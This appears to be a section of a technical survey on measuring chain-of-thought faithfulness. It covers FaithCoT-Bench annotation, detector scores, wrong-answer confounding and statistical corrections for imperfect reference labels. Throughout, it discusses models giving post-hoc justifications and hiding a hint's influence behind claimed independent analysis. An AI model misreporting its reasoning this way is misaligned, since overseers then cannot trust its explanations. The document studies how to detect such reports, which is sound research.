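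An incomplete explanation can mislead even if everything it says is accurate. Someone checking whether a model used a leaked answer needs the chain of thought to mention the leak, not just to describe the later reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence. Omitting a known influence and giving reasons that played no part in the answer are therefore separate target conditions for scoring a faithfulness metric. A metric can detect one and miss the other, so researchers should report its accuracy for each.

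## Labels from human annotators

People can also label explanations by reading them. They can do this for chains of thought that models write without edits or planted hints, which are closer to the ones users see. But faithfulness depends on the model's computation, which annotators can't see.

### How people labeled FaithCoT-Bench

The largest effort of this kind is *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the collection used in several examples above. It posed 378 questions from four domains to four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

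| Source | What it tests | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | Deduction, from a Chinese civil service exam | 100 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 100 |
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 100 |
| HLE-Bio | Specialist biomedical knowledge | 78 |

Two experts in language-model reasoning labeled the chains in three rounds. In the first round, each worked alone and recorded whether each chain was faithful and how confident they were. For unfaithful chains, they also recorded the reason and the steps at fault. In the second round, they discussed the chains they disagreed on or had little confidence about. In the third, they checked each other's labels and discarded any chain they still couldn't agree on.

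Shen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call a random quarter of chains unfaithful, they will agree on 62.5% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.275 / 0.375, or 0.73. Kappa for FaithCoT-Bench ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the domains, which is high. However, it was measured after the annotators had persuaded each other to change labels, so it overstates how often two people would reach the same label independently. Discarding the unresolved chains also removed the hardest cases, which may make metrics look more accurate than they are.

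The instructions told annotators to judge whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, not whether the answer was correct. They allowed for chains that contain errors and are still faithful. Shen and colleagues name two reasons for calling a chain unfaithful, each with four signs:

- **Post-hoc reasoning** (the model chose its answer first and wrote steps to fit): explaining only the chosen option, barely analyzing the rejected ones, revising earlier conclusions to suit the answer, and expressing confidence without evidence.
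- **Spurious reasoning chains** (the steps have no real connection to the question or the answer): skipping essential steps, reversing a claim without explanation, giving weak or irrelevant reasons, and writing mostly incoherent steps.

Skipped steps were the most common sign, in about 24% of cases, followed by explaining only the chosen option, in about 20%. All eight signs are features of the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the internal reasoning, and they treat the signs as practical substitutes for it. They leave it to future work to test whether the signs match how the models decide.

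### What a reader can know

Some signs are strong evidence. In the earlier triangle example, the chain gave the hypotenuse as 16 and then used 13, so the written steps can't have produced the answer. Most of the eight signs are weaker. A model that explains only option B may have chosen B first, or it may have checked B first, found it correct and stopped. A chain with a missing step may omit something the model worked out, or it may accurately reflect that the model skipped the step.

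The published examples show how much annotators had to interpret. In one, the model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that the word didn't stand for anything. Annotators labeled this chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the Greek origin. In another, the only reason given for the label is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

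A "faithful" label is harder to justify, because it means only that the annotators found no sign of unfaithfulness. In the earlier algebra example, a reader who hadn't seen the hint would have had no reason to object to Llama-3.1-8B's derivation of B. Annotators who only read the chains will probably miss unfaithful ones that are well written.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later sentence in a model's reasoning depends on. They took reasoning texts that two models had written for easy math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that the original had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which one, if deleted,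 would change the later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan its approach instead. Most readers would probably expect the later sentence to depend on the one that states the length of the sprints.

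This experiment is strong evidence that readers can't reconstruct how a model uses its own text, but weaker evidence against the FaithCoT-Bench labels. The participants were not experts in language models, and their task was harder than spotting a contradiction. Deletion is also an imperfect reference standard. In the sprint example, deletion changed what the model wrote next, but the model could still have solved the problem in the same way.

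### The eleven detectors

Shen and colleagues, who published the benchmark at ICLR 2026, used the labels to test eleven detectors. Two were baselines, random guessing and perplexity. Five changed the chain or the question by adding mistakes, removing steps, cutting the chain short, paraphrasing it or shuffling the answer options. Two used the model's probabilities. Answer tracing checks whether the answer becomes more probable as the chain proceeds, and information gain measures how much the question helps to predict the chain. The last two were language-model judges. One checked each step for errors, and the other, Faithful-Judge, assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain.

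The main results are F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed unfaithful chains)

Faithful-Judge had the highest F1 for 13 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, with scores from 0.42 to 0.79. But F1 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of chains are unfaithful, because a detector that flags every chain would score 0.75 if 60% of them were unfaithful. Answer tracing had an F1 of 0.76 for Llama on HLE-Bio, close to the best result there, but its kappa with the human labels was only 0.05, barely better than chance.

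The judge also had an advantage because the benchmark's prompt for language-model judges describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions. A judge can therefore agree with the annotators by looking for the same signs in the same text, even if those signs don't show how the model reached its answer.

Other researchers have ranked the detectors differently. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used their own selection of detectors on the same four domains and reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. For Qwen3, early answering scored 0.722 on TruthfulQA and a language-model judge scored 0.571. On AQuA, the judge scored higher, at 0.673 compared with 0.578 for early answering.

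Their own detector, VERITAS, did better than both. It applies the Jacobian lens described earlier to the model's activations and interprets the result with a classifier trained on labeled chains. Its balanced accuracy for Qwen3 averaged 0.749 over the four domains and one further dataset. But a classifier trained on human labels learns whatever distinguishes the chains that annotators marked as unfaithful, which may not be unfaithfulness. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), from the group behind FaithCoT-Bench, also examines a model's internals and scores its detector against these labels. Such a score depends on the annotators' judgment even when the detector uses the model's internals.

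### Wrong answers as a confounder

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) re-analyzes the benchmark and finds that much of what looks like detecting unfaithfulness may be detecting wrong answers. The 39% of chains that end in a wrong answer account for 69% of the chains coded as unfaithful (233 of 340).

A detector that ignores the reasoning and simply flags every chain with a wrong answer had an AUROC of 0.696 on 633 chains. This was higher than any of the algorithmic metrics, all of which were available for these chains. The detector would be useless in practice because it needs the correct answers, but it shows how well a metric can score without measuring faithfulness.

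The GPT-4o-mini judge described earlier did better, with an AUROC of 0.782 on 1,303 chains, compared with about 0.70 for the wrong-answer detector. The judge didn't see the correct answers, but its scores also predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684, so it could partly work out the correct answers.

The usual way to deal with a confounder is to hold it constant. Among chains with wrong answers, the wrong-answer detector flags everything and its AUROC falls to 0.5, so a metric can score higher only by using other information. Angdembay and colleagues therefore scored right and wrong answers separately. The table gives AUROC in each metric's intended direction:

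| Metric | All | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prefix instability | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Longest link between steps | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The third metric uses a smaller language model to count the steps that don't follow from the question and earlier steps. The fourth maps which earlier steps each step relies on and measures how far back they are.

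On the 270 chains with wrong answers, no algorithmic metric was detectably better or worse than chance, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that a modest effect is possible. The interval for step removal, for example, runs from 0.402 to 0.538. The count of unsupported steps can be tested on all 514 wrong answers from the four models, where it scored 0.518 (interval 0.470 to 0.567).

Even on right answers, the count of unsupported steps may have scored well only because longer chains tend to have more of them. The number of steps alone scored about as well, and the share of steps that were unsupported scored no better than chance.

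The judge's score fell from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones, partly because of the mix of subjects, since HLE-Bio makes up 29% of the wrong answers but only 1.5% of the right ones. But the judge also did worse on wrong answers within domains, falling from 0.799 to 0.624 on LogicQA and from 0.724 to 0.604 on TruthfulQA. On AQuA it fell only from 0.905 to 0.880, perhaps because a reader can check written algebra line by line.

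In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) altered or deleted steps in mathematical reasoning and asked three leading models to assess the result. The models often noticed that a chain contained an error but struggled to locate it, and all three rated chains as more complete than they were. Overrating completeness could contribute to the judge's errors, because a judge with this tendency would miss many skipped steps, the annotators' most common reason for calling a chain unfaithful.

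### Were the annotators influenced by the answers?

Models may really give unfaithful explanations more often when their answers are wrong. A model that doesn't know a biomedical fact may guess and then invent a justification. Shen and colleagues interpret the high rates of unfaithfulness on TruthfulQA and HLE-Bio this way.

Alternatively, the annotators may have judged chains more harshly when they knew the answer was wrong. Their instructions were to disregard correctness, but the published records list the correct answer beside the model's, and Angdembay and colleagues accept that the annotators plausibly saw it. In one record, a chain about ancestor worship identifies the main point of a passage as the need for better guidance and management, but then selects option A, that well-guided ceremonies can promote traditional culture. The correct option is B, on strengthening guidance and management.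 The annotator criticized an unexplained leap to A. An annotator without the answer key might have noticed the same leap, since the chain's reasoning favors B, but might also have accepted A as a reasonable summary.

Some earlier labels defined faithfulness in terms of correctness. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counted a chain as unfaithful if wrong reasoning led to a right answer or right reasoning led to a wrong one. Under this rule, an invented argument with a mistake counts as faithful whenever the answer is also wrong.

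Angdembay and colleagues reply that their results hardly change when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label instead of its four-way code, which combines faithfulness with correctness. This doesn't rule out bias, because the yes-or-no labels also come from the benchmark's annotators.

A direct test would be to give annotators the same chains with different answer keys. If one group sees B marked as correct and another sees A, any difference in their labels must come from the key. Hiding the key would be simpler but less effective, since experts can solve many of the questions themselves.

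### The reversed metric

The step-removal metric, soft_faithfulness, gives a chain a high score if deleting its steps changes the probability of the answer. If the human labels are right, its AUROC of 0.349 means that it points the wrong way. The mean scores show where the problem is largest:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled faithful | 0.230 | 0.371 |
| Labeled unfaithful | 0.405 | 0.397 |

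Chains that reached the right answer and that annotators considered faithful got the lowest scores. Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to the two weaknesses of step removal described earlier, namely that a model that really solved the problem can recover a deleted step, while one that made up its argument can rely only on the written steps. On this view, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is faithful.

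Earlier work supports the first half of this explanation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites two studies in which models often kept their conclusions after researchers had disrupted the written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined Lanham and colleagues' measure of how much a model depends on its chain of thought. After correcting for models' bias towards particular answer options, they found that the measure correlated strongly with accuracy across models (R² = 0.74), and that more accurate models tended to look less faithful.

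The alternative explanation is that the labels are wrong. Tests of dependence tend to give low scores when a model can answer correctly without its chain. If annotators tend to call chains with right answers faithful, the labels and the metric will disagree even if the metric is sound. This could explain part of the reversal but not all, because the AUROC was even lower (0.333) among right answers alone, where correctness can't influence the comparison.

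This test does not rule out a broader version of the objection. Easy questions may lead to short, tidy chains that annotators find convincing, and models can also answer easy questions without their chains. The labels would then reflect how plausible the chains seem, while the metric would reflect how difficult the questions are. To test this, researchers could compare chains for questions that are equally hard for the model to answer without a chain. If the reversal disappeared, differences in difficulty would be the likely cause.

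Angdembay and colleagues also looked for the reversal without using annotators. They took questions that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the chains that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They counted these as unfaithful and compared them with chains for questions that the model had solved without a hint. All the answers compared were right, yet the metric was again reversed, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

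This result rules out annotator bias as the only cause, but it is not independent evidence that the metric fails to measure faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues point out that the chains counted as faithful all came from questions the model could already solve, so deleting their steps should have little effect. The hint labels are also open to dispute, because some chains labeled unfaithful may only be incomplete, and a high score would then be reasonable.

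The metric's code is another source of uncertainty, because the benchmark's release includes the scores but not the module that calculated them. When Angdembay and colleagues rebuilt the metric from its description, their scores for 30 chains correlated with the published ones at 0.71. The reversal therefore applies to the published scores, and other versions of step removal could give somewhat different results.

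### Labels that changed

The 69% figure comes from a version of the data released in May 2026. The paper by Shen and colleagues gives different counts:

| | Paper | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers | 52% | 69% |

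The release has 120 more chains than the paper, but additions alone can't explain the changes, because the number of unfaithful chains with right answers fell by 78. The wrong-answer detector would have an AUROC of about 0.64 with the paper's counts, compared with about 0.70 with the release's. Shen and colleagues describe the association between correctness and faithfulness as weak, and it was weaker in their data than in the later release.

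The older labels are no longer publicly available, so nobody can repeat the re-analysis on them. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the 69% depends on which release is used. They put more weight on the finding that metrics do worse on wrong answers, but they could test that finding only on the later labels.

The documentation error mentioned earlier swapped the benchmark's codes for right and wrong answers. A researcher who trusted the documentation would have concluded that only 31% of unfaithful chains had wrong answers, and that the metrics failed on right answers. Even with the correct codes, 56 of the 1,303 chains have a four-way code that conflicts with their yes-or-no label.

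### Do detectors trained on other labels agree with people?

Human labels are scarce, so researchers often produce unfaithful chains deliberately. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether such chains resemble the ones that annotators call unfaithful. They trained probes on a model's internal activations, using two kinds of artificial data, then tested the probes against the human labels.

For the first kind, they gave a model the correct answer to a math problem and told it to write convincing reasoning that led to it. Probes could distinguish this reasoning from the same model's ordinary solutions in all seven models tested. The second kind consisted of the hint-induced chains described above, 185 from Llama and 70 from Qwen. Probes could also distinguish these from ordinary solutions.

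The table shows how well the probes then predicted the human labels, measured by AUROC averaged over the model's layers. The hints in this comparison came from math problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written to order | Wrong answers | 0.431 | Not given |
| Reasoning written to order | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced answer changes | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
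| Hint-induced answer changes | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 was significantly above chance (p = 0.034 after correcting for testing two models). The pattern switched when the researchers used hints on LogicQA questions instead. Qwen's probes carried over weakly, averaging 0.553, and Llama's did not. The researchers describe the LogicQA result as exploratory.

The successful transfer is surprising because the hint-induced chains all end in right answers, yet the probes worked on chains that end in wrong ones. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the transfer. The hints were used only on questions the model had failed, but a probe given only the questions did not transfer (0.413). A classifier given only the text did not transfer either (0.476). It is still unknown what the two sets of chains have in common.

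The samples are small, so a failure to carry over may reflect a lack of data. The human-labeled sets contained 144 wrong answers for Llama and 126 for Qwen, and Llama had only 26 unfaithful chains with right answers. Some of the hint labels are also doubtful. When the researchers asked Llama the same questions again without the hint, it answered 59% of them correctly, which suggests that many of its answers might have changed even without the hint. Llama got only 47 of its 185 questions wrong on both of two further attempts. Training on those 47 gave a similar average of 0.596, but the result was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

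Angdembay and colleagues conclude that unfaithful reasoning written on request is the easiest kind to produce and detect, but a poor substitute for unfaithful reasoning that occurs naturally. This is a useful warning for anyone who tests a metric only on such data, though the conclusion depends on treating the human labels as the better standard. If the annotators were partly judging plausibility, a probe that detected real unfaithfulness could still fail to predict their labels.

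## How errors in the reference distort measured accuracy

Every source of labels described so far produces some wrong labels. Researchers who know how often the labels are wrong can calculate the effect on a metric's measured accuracy, but only if they also assume something about how the label errors relate to the metric's own errors.

### Independent errors

The simplest assumption is conditional independence. It means that the metric flags unfaithful explanations at the same rate whether the reference labels them correctly or wrongly, and that its rate for faithful explanations doesn't depend on the reference's label either.

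In a hypothetical set of 1,000 explanations, 300 are unfaithful. The metric has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 each. The reference has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| True state | Reference label | Explanations | Metric flags | Metric passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | 240 | 216 | 24 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 70 | 7 | 63 |
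| Faithful | Faithful | 630 | 63 | 567 |

The reference labels 310 explanations unfaithful, and the metric flags 223 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 72%. The metric passes 573 of the 690 explanations labeled faithful, so its apparent specificity is 83%. Its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Sensitivity appears lower mostly because the reference mislabels 70 faithful explanations as unfaithful. The metric correctly passes 63 of these, but each one is counted as a miss.

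In general, let π be the prevalence, Se and Sp the metric's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference. Then

apparent sensitivity = [π·Se·Seᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵣ)] / [π·Seᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ)]

apparent specificity = [π(1 − Se)(1 − Seᵣ) + (1 − π)·Sp·Spᵣ] / [π(1 − Seᵣ) + (1 − π)·Spᵣ]

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same formulas for medical tests, in numbers of patients.

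Errors in the reference lower measured sensitivity more when unfaithful explanations are rare, because false alarms then make up more of the group the reference labels "unfaithful". *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with a prevalence of 10% and a reference that is right 90% of the time for both positive and negative cases. A classifier's true sensitivity is 80%, but its measured sensitivity is 50%.

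These labels also limit the apparent accuracy of any metric with independent errors. Against the reference in the table, a perfect metric would have an apparent sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 91%, because those are the shares of "unfaithful" and "faithful" labels that are correct. The label errors multiply Youden's index by 0.69, the sum of the two shares minus 1, so a true index of 0.80 becomes 0.55. AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so a true value of 0.80 would appear as 0.71. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent formula to train classifiers on corrupted labels.

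If the labels are better than chance, annotation errors that are independent of the metric's errors can pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it. Such errors therefore can't explain why soft_faithfulness had an AUROC of 0.349 in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Apart from sampling error, either the metric ranks chains backwards or its errors are correlated with the annotators' errors.

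### Recovering the true accuracy

If the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formulas can be solved for the metric's:

sensitivity = (flags × Spᵣ − flags labeled faithful) / (number labeled unfaithful − N(1 − Spᵣ))

specificity = (passes × Seᵣ − passes labeled unfaithful) / (number labeled faithful − N(1 − Seᵣ))

where N is the total number of explanations. In the example, the metric flags 340 explanations, 117 of them labeled faithful. The first formula gives (340 × 0.9 − 117) / (310 − 100) = 0.9, the true value.

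The corrected accuracy depends heavily on what researchers assume about the reference. Sherwin takes a study of 110 patients with an apparent sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.80. If the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the corrected figures are 0.91 and 0.86. If the reference has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, they are 0.85 and 1.00. The formula actually gives 1.015 for that last specificity, slightly above the maximum of 1, which suggests that the assumed figures can't all be right.

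This correction is more likely to give impossible values when the condition is very rare or very common. The denominator for sensitivity is the number of "unfaithful" labels minus the expected number of false ones, which is close to zero when the condition is rare. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which the correction worked well at moderate prevalences but could give impossible results below 10% or above 90%.

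They also compared it with a second correction, attributed to Brenner. For a test for precancerous cells, the first method raised estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89, while the second lowered it to 0.50. Sherwin suspects that they misread Brenner's equations, which predict apparent accuracy from true accuracy. Applying such equations to already distorted figures would distort them again.

Nobody has measured the sensitivity and specificity of faithfulness labels against a better reference. The formulas are still useful for checking whether the conclusion about a metric holds across a range of plausible values of both.

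### Mislabeled pairs

Diagnosticity needs only one error rate. Let D be the share of pairs that a metric really ranks correctly, with ties counting half, and let e be the share of pairs in which the "faithful" and "unfaithful" labels are the wrong way round. When the labels are reversed, a correct ranking counts as wrong and a wrong one counts as correct. If the metric is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, then

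observed D = (1 − e)D + e(1 − D)

which rearranges to

observed D − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(D − 0.5)

If the reference's error rate e is 0.2, an observed accuracy of 0.60 implies a true accuracy of 0.5 + 0.10 / 0.6, or about 0.67. If e = 0.4, it implies a true accuracy of 1.0, so even a perfect metric would score only 0.60. At e = 0.5, every metric scores 0.5. Above that, metrics that are better than chance score below 0.5. For example, with e = 0.7, a metric that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would score 0.38.

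Pairs in which both explanations are equally faithful, as when an edited model has only lost the old fact, have a milder effect. If nothing else tilts the metric toward one explanation, it is scored as correct on half of these pairs on average. If t is the share of such pairs, the factor becomes 1 − 2e − t.

Perplexity is not a reliable way to estimate e in the formula for the Analogy task, because it also reflects the different wording of the two explanations. Zaman and Srivastava treat it only as an "indicative measure" of whether an edit worked. The faithful explanation had the lower perplexity in fewer than half of the Analogy pairs. If only those pairs were counted as correctly labeled, e would be above 0.5, and every ranking of metrics on the task would have to be reversed.

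The scores limit what e could be. With Gemma, CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on chains of thought, which under the formula requires e to be at most about 0.06 or at least about 0.94. If e were 0.6, every metric would have to score between 0.4 and 0.6, yet early answering and filler tokens both scored above 0.8. So unless nearly all the labels were reversed, either perplexity is a poor guide to e on this task, or the metrics' errors are related to the label errors. The formula doesn't show which extreme is right, since CC-SHAP would get the same score if it were almost perfect and e were 0.05, or if it were almost always wrong and e were 0.95.

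### Shared errors

Now suppose that the metric makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference. It agrees with every label, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, however inaccurate it is. For the 1,000 explanations above, this reverses the order of merit:

| Metric | True sensitivity / specificity | Apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 77% / 91% |
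| Errs independently of the reference | 90% / 90% | 72% / 83% |
| Copies the reference | 80% / 90% | 100% / 100% |

The least accurate metric can look the best if it copies the reference's errors. Complete copying is unlikely, but partial overlap in errors can also greatly inflate measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example where the reference finds only half of the true cases. A new test with a sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96% if its results have a correlation of 0.4 with the reference's among patients who have the disease.

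Overlapping errors also make the corrections inaccurate, often in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose that the metric in the first example still flags 340 explanations and keeps its true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, but 243 of its flags match "unfaithful" labels instead of 223. Its apparent sensitivity is then 78% and its specificity 86%. The correction for independent errors raises these to 99.5% and 94%. Both values are possible, so the researcher can't tell from them that they are too high. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the corrections they tested performed poorly when the two tests' errors were related, and suggested alternatives such as latent class models, which treat the true state as unknown.

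Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume that errors are independent if the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. A language-model judge scored against human annotators fails this condition because both read the same text. For example, both may accept the coherent derivation of B that Llama-3.1-8B wrote after seeing a hint, even if the derivation played no part in the answer. The table would count this shared mistake as a correct pass. Both may also reject a clumsy but accurate explanation, and a wrong answer may make both more suspicious. Shared errors could therefore make the judge's measured AUROC of 0.782 on FaithCoT-Bench higher than its true AUROC, whereas independent label errors would make it lower.

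A metric that measures how much the answer depends on the text works differently, but its errors may still be related to the annotators' errors. On easy questions, annotators may find tidy chains convincing while the metric gives them low scores. The two would then disagree more often than if their errors were independent, and comparing the judge and the metric on these labels would favor the judge even if both were equally accurate.

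### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Using a second language model as the reference does not guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten language-model judges on 1,133 pairs of answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. It estimated that even when all ten judges agreed, they provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The shared errors did not come mainly from using related models. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, but the average between different models was still 0.24.

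*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also checked whether errors in the reference labels could have created the correlation, since two judges who are both right will both appear wrong if the label is wrong. Reversing up to 10% of the labels at random raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226, so random label errors are probably not the main cause.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The judges may share a fault, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges weren't given. The paper says its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

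*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. All these studies concern the quality of answers, not the faithfulness of explanations, so their correlations may not carry over. But a judge could plausibly accept an invented justification because it would have written the same one.

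### From accuracy to faithfulness rates

Most studies of faithfulness report a rate, such as the share of a model's chains of thought that acknowledge a hint, rather than a metric's accuracy. The metric's errors directly affect that rate. In Young's comparison, described at the beginning, the rate for the same chains was 74.4% with a phrase search, 82.6% with the search and a panel of language models, and 69.7% with a single language model.

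For individual models, the panel method and the single model differ by between 2.6 and 30.6 percentage points, and not always in the same direction:

| Model | Phrase search | Search, then panel | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

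The panel method ranks OLMo-3.1-32B ninth of the twelve models, while the single model ranks it third. Their disagreements on individual chains are mostly in one direction. Among the 2,034 chains with a sycophancy hint, the panel method alone counts 883 as faithful, and the single model alone counts 2.

Much of this comes from different definitions of faithfulness. In a typical case, the chain mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that careful analysis also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the chain mentions the professor. The single model counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis, not the hint. Young calls the first standard "mention" and the second "dependence", and considers both defensible.

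The panel was also meant to apply the second standard. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study that describes the classifiers in detail, explains that the panel and the single model were both asked whether the chain depends on the hint to reach its answer. But the panel saw only the chains in which the phrase search had found nothing. A chain that mentioned the professor counted as faithful without the panel judging it.

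Differences in definition can't explain all the disagreement, however. The panel method calls a chain unfaithful only when the search finds no phrase and most of the panel answers "no". In 722 of these cases, the single model answered "yes" to the same question. Nearly 300 of them involve the metadata hint, where a phrase such as "the expected format" could be a veiled reference to the hidden answer or just a figure of speech. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each chain, so it may have missed some references.

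Young's figures for the phrase search average 74.4% across models but about 82% across types of hint, so it is hard to say how many chains the panel added. Without hand-labeled chains, the sensitivity and specificity of each classifier are also unknown.

Comparisons between studies are harder still. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young measured 74.8% using a single-model judge. Young offers three likely reasons: the newer study's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

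### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When a metric's sensitivity and specificity are known, researchers can correct a rate for its errors. A metric flags some unfaithful explanations rightly and some faithful ones wrongly, so the share it flags is

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for the true share of unfaithful explanations gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language-model judges. If a metric flags 30% of explanations, the corrected share depends on its accuracy as follows:

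| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 28.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | −9.1% |

In the first row, the correction is small because the errors nearly cancel. Of 1,000 explanations, 286 are unfaithful. The metric misses 57 of them but wrongly flags 71 faithful ones, so the measured rate is almost right even though about 128 verdicts are wrong. In the fourth row, a specificity of 0.7 means the metric would flag 30% of explanations even if all of them were faithful, so a published rate of 30% would be no evidence of unfaithfulness.

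The denominator is Youden's index, so a small index magnifies any error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the metric's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the rate. If the sensitivity and specificity in the fourth row were estimated from 200 unfaithful and 200 faithful explanations, the interval would still run from 0% to nearly 10%, no matter how many unlabeled explanations are scored with the metric. It would be wider if Lee and colleagues did not cut off impossible values below zero.

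With an accurate judge, the correction is often minor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to check whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for these error rates barely changes a raw rate of 20%, but it lowers a raw rate of 5%, about the lowest in that study, to roughly 2%, since most of the matches at that level would be false positives.

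With few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result. Its labeling form also showed annotators the judge's verdict, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. That would make the judge look more accurate than it was and the correction too small.

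### One correction for several models

Labels are expensive, so researchers may want to measure a judge's accuracy once and apply the same correction to every model. This is safe only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose 20% of explanations are unfaithful for both model A and model B, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. It flags 24% of A's explanations and 32% of B's. Correcting both with A's figures gives 20% for A and 31% for B. The correction widens the gap between the models from 8 points to 11, when the true gap is zero.

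*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem occurs with real judges. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its Youden's index was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

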